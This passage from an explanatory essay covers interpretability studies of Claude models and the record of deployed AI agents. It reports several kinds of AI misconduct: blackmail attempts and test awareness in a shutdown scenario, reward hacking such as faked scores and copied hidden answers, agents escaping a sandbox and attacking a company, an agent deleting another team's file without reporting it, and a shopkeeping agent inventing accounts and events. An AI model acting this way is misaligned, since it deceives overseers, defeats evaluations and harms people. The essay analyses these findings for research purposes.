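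They then added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the new word 70% of the time, usually changing the rest of the line to fit. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about a meadow's "verdant green". The planned word therefore affects the words leading up to it, much as Leela's representation of later moves affects its current one. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Claude may not always plan, or the substitute network may have missed some plans.

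### Familiar names and invented facts

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude responds that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". Training as an assistant has trained it not to guess. Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations, and an unfamiliar name makes them more active. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

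The same mechanism can fail without any editing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised the name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. The features seem to indicate that a name is familiar, and Claude invented an answer partly because it used that signal in place of knowledge of what the person had written.

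This account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the edits had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The Karpathy example is a single case, so it doesn't show what share of invented facts arise this way. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

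### Words that a model is ready to say

A later study looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later. For each layer, they calculated

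*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

where *h* is the list of activations at a position. The average covers 1,000 prompts, and it includes effects on later positions as well as the current one. Averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt. Combined with the model's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, *J* gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Activations that lie far along the "spider" direction would, in an average context, make the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

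For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers measured how far the activations lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions. When they swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the new intermediate step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate steps took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, rather than the edit changing the answer directly because the "ant" direction included some of the answer,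 "6".

A useful representation of a fact should also work for more than one question. Swapping the model's internal representation of France for that of China made it give China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, so the model may have stored it in a form that the lens does not capture well.

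The word directions account for only a small part of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions, usually 25 at most, the *J-space*. In a further test, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, without using the lens, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately in 90 two-step questions:

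| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two word directions | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the concept's representation. A probe could therefore detect a concept mainly from activity that hardly affects the answer. Researchers who based an edit on that probe might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

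### Used for one task and not for another

Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
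| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, but the edit changed only answers that required the model to name the language or reason from it. To continue the passage, the model must have used other information about the language. The model therefore uses the "Spanish" direction in only some tasks, and the same appeared to be true of the grids of words in prompts.

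The lens sometimes shows nothing for information that a model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text and break its lines at the right width, so it must track their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. An auditor relying on the lens would have missed the line-length representation while the model was continuing the text, and could miss a well-practised harmful behaviour for the same reason.

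Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the study, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The comparison is partial because the theory relies on recurrent connections in the brain, while the J-space spreads information through a single pass of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that the results don't demonstrate experience or its absence.

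### Reasoning that stays off the page

The lens can also show a calculation that a model does not write down. Opus 4.5 correctly answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top first, then 42 about eight per cent of the network's depth later, and 49 in the last layers. Each step uses some of the model's fixed number of layers.

To see what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. With the strongest version of this edit, Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of the two-step questions right. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. On school mathematics problems, it lost much less accuracy when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Written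 steps seem to replace some of the intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

Models' ability to reason without writing out their steps limits what people can learn from reading a chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

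### The user's situation

A model can answer people's questions better if it represents something about the person asking. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude messages from a user who had taken Tylenol for pain, either 1,000 mg, a normal dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. At the "is" in "all my pain is gone", the lens showed "safe" and "safely" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The model had assessed the user's situation before it reached the user's request.

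By comparison, in the base model, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. In another test, users asked for practical help, such as how to preserve a relative's letters, and mentioned a recent death in passing. In nine such prompts, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked near the top of the lens's output while Claude was still reading the prompt. In the base model, they tended to appear only when the reply began.

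The base model wrote similar replies, so a model doesn't need this early assessment to respond with sympathy. The researchers only read the activations and did not change them, so the early assessment may have had little effect on Claude's reply. An experiment that swapped "dangerous" for "safe" in the activations while Claude was reading would show whether its advice depends on this representation. The prompts also stated the dose or the death outright, which makes them a weaker test than prompts where Claude must infer something the user has not mentioned, such as their age or expertise.

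### Whether the model is being tested

Evaluation awareness is the clearest case where a model's representation of its own situation could affect safety. If a model behaves well because it represents the scenario as a test, its test results may not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues studied a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the assistant down that day. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat" and "survival". These words could be associations with the emails' content, so they are weak evidence that the model was considering blackmail. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional".

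The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens connected with tests and artificial situations, including "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the edit:

| | Unedited | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the edited runs, or about 7%. In the great majority of the others, it still refused, usually because it judged blackmail to be wrong. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

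These figures compare edited runs with unedited ones, so they can't separate the loss of test recognition from other effects of removing 28 directions. A comparison with runs that had 28 unrelated word directions removed would help, but it wouldn't resolve the ambiguity of "fake", which does not refer only to tests. The word also appeared in the lens when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 decided to insert an invented bug into a program and present it as a discovery. Removing its direction may therefore weaken a model's representation of dishonesty as well as its recognition of tests, and either change could make blackmail more likely.

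Anthropic has also run such interventions as part of its safety checks before releasing models. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's system card for that model, the report on its abilities and risks. According to the card, suppressing representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system's operator. It had limited effects on other evaluations.

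Anthropic gives two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in ordinary conditions than its test results suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. Mowshowitz says this should not be hard to test. For example, researchers could check whether the same representations become active during real misuse attempts, and whether suppressing them there makes the model more compliant. He adds that the edits made the model mention being tested less often but may have had little effect on its unstated awareness of being tested.

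More recent models represent the difference between evaluations and real use more clearly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish the two and that, much more often than earlier models, it says it is being tested. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest. A model can accurately represent whether it is being tested and behave almost the same in both cases, so the accuracy of a probe for evaluation awareness does not measure how misleading the tests are.

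### Emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the same direction encodes an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues also showed that changing these directions affects the model's behaviour, including blackmail and sycophancy in tests. This is stronger evidence than reading emotions from the directions, since averaged word vectors can also identify much of the emotion in a story. But if desperation has one direction for everyone, adding it could make the model represent the user or the situation as desperate, as well as the assistant. A change in behaviour alone would not show which of these caused it.

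Stanford's Luo Lab concludes from these experiments that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models. The lens gives one example of what such monitoring might look for. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and began to invent one, "panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where its plan changed. This suggests that something like panic led to the change, but showing that would require editing the representation.

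A simpler experiment shows how a stated emotion can lead to a choice. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last result had made it either happy or sad. The model chose A again when told it was happy and B when told it was sad. Before it answered, the lens showed "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping the directions for these two words reversed the choice in both cases. Because the edit acted on the strategy, it shows how the model used the stated emotion but doesn't show that the model had that emotion.

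In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions in the first third of the layers where the J-space seems to operate, then asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness. The models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions became mechanical and contained much less language about feelings. Other changes of the same size had little effect, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general.

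The same thing happened when the models described another person's experience, such as waiting by the phone for bad news. The descriptions remained detailed but read more like a log of events. The edit therefore seems to remove something the models use to write about anyone's experience. The result provides no evidence of a separate representation of Claude's own feelings.

### The model's own character

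Training as an assistant gives a model a usual way of behaving, but the model can also play other characters. Lu and colleagues, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found that models represent the assistant in much the same way as they represent human and fictional character types. If so, the assistant might be one of many characters the model can play.

Lens readings suggest that training also leads the model to represent the difference between its usual assistant character and others it plays. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, including a cynic, a demon and a poet. They also gave it 12 conversations in which the assistant's replies gradually moved away from Claude's usual behaviour. In both settings, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the lens at the start of the assistant's turn. These words did not appear when the instructions identified the assistant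 as Claude, and they never ranked highly in the base model.

This representation does not always correct the model's behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers found out which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food, then began its reply with the other choice. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more so than in the base model. Yet the model went on to argue for the choice it had been given in 88% of cases, and it never argued for its original preference. When the researchers began its reply with a factual error or a view that clearly didn't fit the person described, it argued for the given answer only 3% of the time. The model could therefore change its position partway through a reply, but it didn't do so when the opening conflicted only with its own preference.

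Other experiments used models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As it began replying to ordinary requests for code, "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens, though nothing in the requests suggested deception. Another had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the question was a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to a comparison model without the hidden aim. Researchers had trained both models to have these aims, so it is unclear whether the lens would detect an aim that arose by accident and that nobody knew to look for.

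In the most direct test of character, Gurnee and colleagues stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through 10,000 tasks and asked it to reflect on honesty or the principles that applied. They trained it to answer based on Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, but did not train it on how to continue the tasks. Its behaviour in uninterrupted tasks still improved, and "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" became more prominent in the lens. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. Training a model on what it would say about its principles can therefore change representations that also guide its actions.

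### Side effects and ordinary use

A successful edit may push a model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Lindsey and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym by activating the synonym features at six times their normal strength. The change took effect at about four times normal strength, with similar thresholds in English, French and Chinese. This consistency suggests that the features help the model choose between synonyms and antonyms, but the edit is a poor guide to how much they contribute at normal strength.

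Edits can also damage abilities they were not meant to affect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed more word directions from Sonnet 4.5, or removed them from later layers, its descriptions of experience tended to become incoherent. In Haiku 4.5, the descriptions became incoherent before their style changed. A model that behaves worse after an edit may have lost the ability to follow the situation, and researchers can only rule this out by testing other abilities or making an unrelated change of the same size.

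Gurnee and colleagues studied the attention heads that carry J-space content from one token to later ones. They switched off the top 1% of these heads and, in a separate test, the same number of random heads in the same layers. Switching off the top heads reduced how often the model could report a concept that the researchers had added to its activations from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. On ordinary text, the model's top prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The effect of the edit was therefore fairly specific, but not completely so.

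Even a well-controlled edit in a test scenario does not show how often the same behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The blackmail scenario combines a threat to the assistant, damaging information about the person responsible and very little time, and few real conversations contain all three. The rate of 13 in 180 depends on that combination as well as on the edit. To estimate a rate for deployment, researchers would need to know how often users put a model in comparable situations and what it does in them without the edit.

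## What the record of deployed systems shows

Most people judge AI systems by what they do in ordinary use, where nobody controls the inputs and observers have to infer a state representation or a transition model from behaviour alone. Successes and mistakes both have several possible explanations. A system may make a mistake because it has no accurate model of its situation, or because of gaps in its training data, the behaviour that training rewarded, its tools or instructions, or a failure to use a sound internal model.

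### Marcus's argument from errors

In 2025, Marcus argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models' reasoning failures are part of a deeper problem, their lack of robust models of the world. He opened with an AI-generated video of a chess game in which the player with black reaches across the board and slides an opponent's pawn several squares sideways. According to The Decoder's *Gary Marcus calls the belief in LLM understanding*, he told the former world champion Garry Kasparov that language models repeat the rules of chess but have no internal sense of what is happening on the board.

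The video is weak evidence about language models because a video generator learns to produce plausible pictures, and a pawn moving sideways barely affects how plausible a picture looks. Illegal moves from a language model are better evidence, but inferring from them that the model lacks an accurate representation of the board assumes that it would use one if it had it. The chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity attacked apparently did not always do so.

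*ChessBench* (2026), a paper that names Claude.ai as its author, examines why the model makes illegal chess moves. Claude Opus chose legal moves 8% of the time without help and 73% of the time when given a list of the legal moves. The paper concludes that the model fails to maintain an adequate internal board. The improvement fits that conclusion, because the model can use the list to move legally without knowing where the pieces are. But every move on the list is legal, so another problem must explain why 27% of its choices were still not legal. Claude may have ignored the list or written its moves in the wrong form, and the same problem may have caused some of the illegal moves without the list.

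Invented facts are harder still to interpret. In the one case Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude seems to have credited a researcher with a paper they didn't write because it recognised the researcher's name. A model with extensive knowledge of the world could make this mistake if it misjudged the limits of that knowledge. Training that rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance would also produce this behaviour.

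Marcus now mainly questions how robust such models are, so occasional errors are still relevant to the dispute, but only if someone can establish what caused them.

### An AI shopkeeper

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the shopkeeper Claudius. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Each slot in the machine held about 10 products, and the inventory could hold about 30 of each. Claudius could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers through Anthropic's chat system.

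The AI shopkeeper Claudius lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Claudius also repeatedly set the wrong prices and invented an account on the payment service Venmo, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*. It was good at some parts of the job, such as finding suppliers of unusual products, but Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

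On 1 April, Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer who could deliver products in person. When employees pointed out that a language model has no body or clothes, it sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security staff. It later decided that the episode was an April Fools' joke and described a meeting with security that never happened. Anthropic did not know why the episode began or how Claudius recovered.

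Each failure has more than one plausible cause. Claudius may have sold the cubes at a loss because it had lost track of what they cost. Or it may have known the cost and given in because training as an assistant had made it too accommodating. A simple test is to have it calculate the profit on a sale just before agreeing to the price. If it gave the right figure and still sold at a loss, its record of the shop would not be the problem.

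Claudius's claim to be human looks like an error in its representation of itself, but it may have been playing a role without keeping that role separate from its own situation. Its instructions cast it as the owner of a business, and nearly every business owner in its training text is a person. We can't tell from the transcript of a single episode whether it represented itself as human or merely wrote what a human owner might write.

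### What changed when the shop had better records

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a customer database, a view of its inventory and improved web search. It added two more agents, Seymour Cash as chief executive and Clothius to make branded merchandise.

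Claudius's shop improved and expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reports that it became profitable, although Claudius still made legal errors and customers could still manipulate it. On one day the shop took $408.75, or 208% of its daily target. Its revenue for the quarter was then $2,649.20, about 18% of its $15,000 target. These figures don't show whether the shop reached its quarterly target or how much of the revenue was profit.

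The inventory view and the customer database stored the state of the shop outside the model, so Claudius no longer had to work out its stock from a long series of messages and notes. The improvement is consistent with Claudius having tracked the shop poorly before, but doesn't establish it, because Anthropic changed the model as well as the tools, and a human shopkeeper would also do better with a stock list.

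Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic introduced the chief executive, Seymour Cash, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*. A manager mainly changes a shopkeeper's instructions, not its ability to understand the shop, so the fall suggests that some of the earlier losses came from excessive generosity. But Seymour Cash may also have given Claudius information by reminding it of costs and targets.

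To separate these causes, Anthropic could run the old model with the new records and the new model with the old tools, with the same customers. Neither test was part of the two phases. The results do show that changes to the whole system can turn a failing agent into a profitable one, which counts against treating the first phase as proof of a fixed limit in language models. They can't be used to determine how accurately either model represented the shop internally.

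### A new algorithm

Language models have solved problems that nobody had solved before, which anyone who thinks they only match shallow patterns has to explain. One example involves the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Researchers already had an algorithm that runs in linear time (the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network), but it makes random choices. They had sought a version without randomness for decades.

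Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) wrote that the main ideas of *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it among that week's results in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), where he says that this kind of AI use has become standard.

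Other papers from the same month describe different divisions of labour. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), which concerns a related problem about spanning trees, Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first version of the algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard to approximate. The human researchers then found a simpler way to divide up the network and replaced one of the algorithm's subroutines. In *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), OpenAI's models helped develop only some of the proofs. Readers can therefore infer little about where a paper's ideas came from if they know only that it used AI.

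Simple memorisation does not explain the new algorithm, because a model can't have copied a result that didn't exist. It might still have combined familiar techniques. That explanation is harder to apply to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who said the proof used a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that specialists had relied on. She also found the paper badly written and many of its citations irrelevant. An unfamiliar construction is evidence against mere recombination, though a long search guided by a proof checker might also find one without much understanding.

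These results provide little evidence about whether models track hidden state. A proof's definitions and earlier steps are all written in the text, unlike the state of an Othello board, so a model can reread them. A model that proves theorems must handle long chains of consequences, but it can do much of this in text. The finished proof doesn't show whether the model's activations also contain a compact representation of the mathematics.

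### Fifty physics calculations

Physics problems allow a closer look because researchers can compare several models' mistakes. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. An expert in the relevant area would typically need up to a day for one of them. The researchers ran each agent once with web search and once without:

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
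|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Most agents did nearly as well without web access, although many problems depend on detailed formulas from earlier papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. Critics could therefore say that the models recalled a method and filled in new numbers.

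Recall wasn't enough for one problem, which adapted a published calculation about a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole, from five dimensions to four. With web access, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer, as we would expect from shallow pattern-matching. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made the necessary changes and solved it. Opus made a similar mistake on a different problem, taking the starting conditions from a paper it had found instead of from the question. Without web access, it used the right conditions, so it was able to set up the problem correctly and the mistake came from using the paper.

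Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers had leaked, because some of the experts used AI tools to prepare their solutions. Leaks would not explain several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers, however, because the experts' own solutions to those problems contained subtle errors. Chandra and colleagues initially marked Astra's answers wrong, then discovered the errors and found that Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions.

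The agents could also write and run programs. In one problem, air or water flows over a flat plate, and the expected method is to simulate the fluid numerically. The simulation program serves as a transition model outside the model's activations, like those that models wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

A high score can also come from cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Chandra and colleagues searched the agents' logs automatically and found no agent that had escaped the restrictions on web access. Restricting web access also had little effect on the scores, so looking up answers online is unlikely to explain them.

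### Cheating requires a model of the test

Agents differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by a security start-up in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting what it had done. The average share of runs with cheating was:

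| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

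The agent that deleted the file may not have understood that another team needed it. Other kinds of cheating require a good understanding of the situation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small predictive model. It read the program that would check its work and inferred that the checker never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented but plausible scores. To avoid the task this way, the agent used an accurate transition model of the checker, predicting how the checker would respond to a submission it had not yet made.

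Agents have done the same on a larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A high rate of cheating therefore does not show that a model lacks an accurate picture of its environment.

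### How much architecture can explain

Attributing these differences to the models' architectures requires knowing how the architectures differ. Gray Swan lists both GPT-6.2 models, Gemini 4 Neon, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen as having closed weights, so outside researchers can't inspect the networks. They can examine the open-weight models' designs, but those models also differ in training data and in what their developers rewarded, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate these causes. The fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 is no easier to interpret, because a new version may differ in several ways at once.

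Thaman compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning that rewarded its results. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the difference appeared in all four groups of tasks. Two models with the same architecture can therefore differ more than twentyfold in how often they cheat. The later training differed in other respects too, so Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. Because both models have the same architecture, the comparison can't show whether architecture also affects cheating.

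*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, separates the ability to cheat from the tendency to do so. It describes two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, that received the same fine-tuning on examples of cheating. When told to look for new loopholes, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Since the models could recognise loopholes about equally well, that ability doesn't explain why GPT-OSS used them more often. The difference could come from their architectures or from what they had learned before the fine-tuning.

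Instructions and environment also have large effects on how a model behaves, even when its weights stay the same. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. Stricter prompts cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but raised it in four models. Some agents also switched from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own infrastructure. In Thaman's benchmark, making the environment more secure reduced cheating by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. In one task, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a hidden folder in two steps, while the honest method takes about eight. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

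The comparison between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 kept nearly everything except the architecture the same. Commercial models differ in too many ways for their published cheating rates to show how much of the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is due to architecture.
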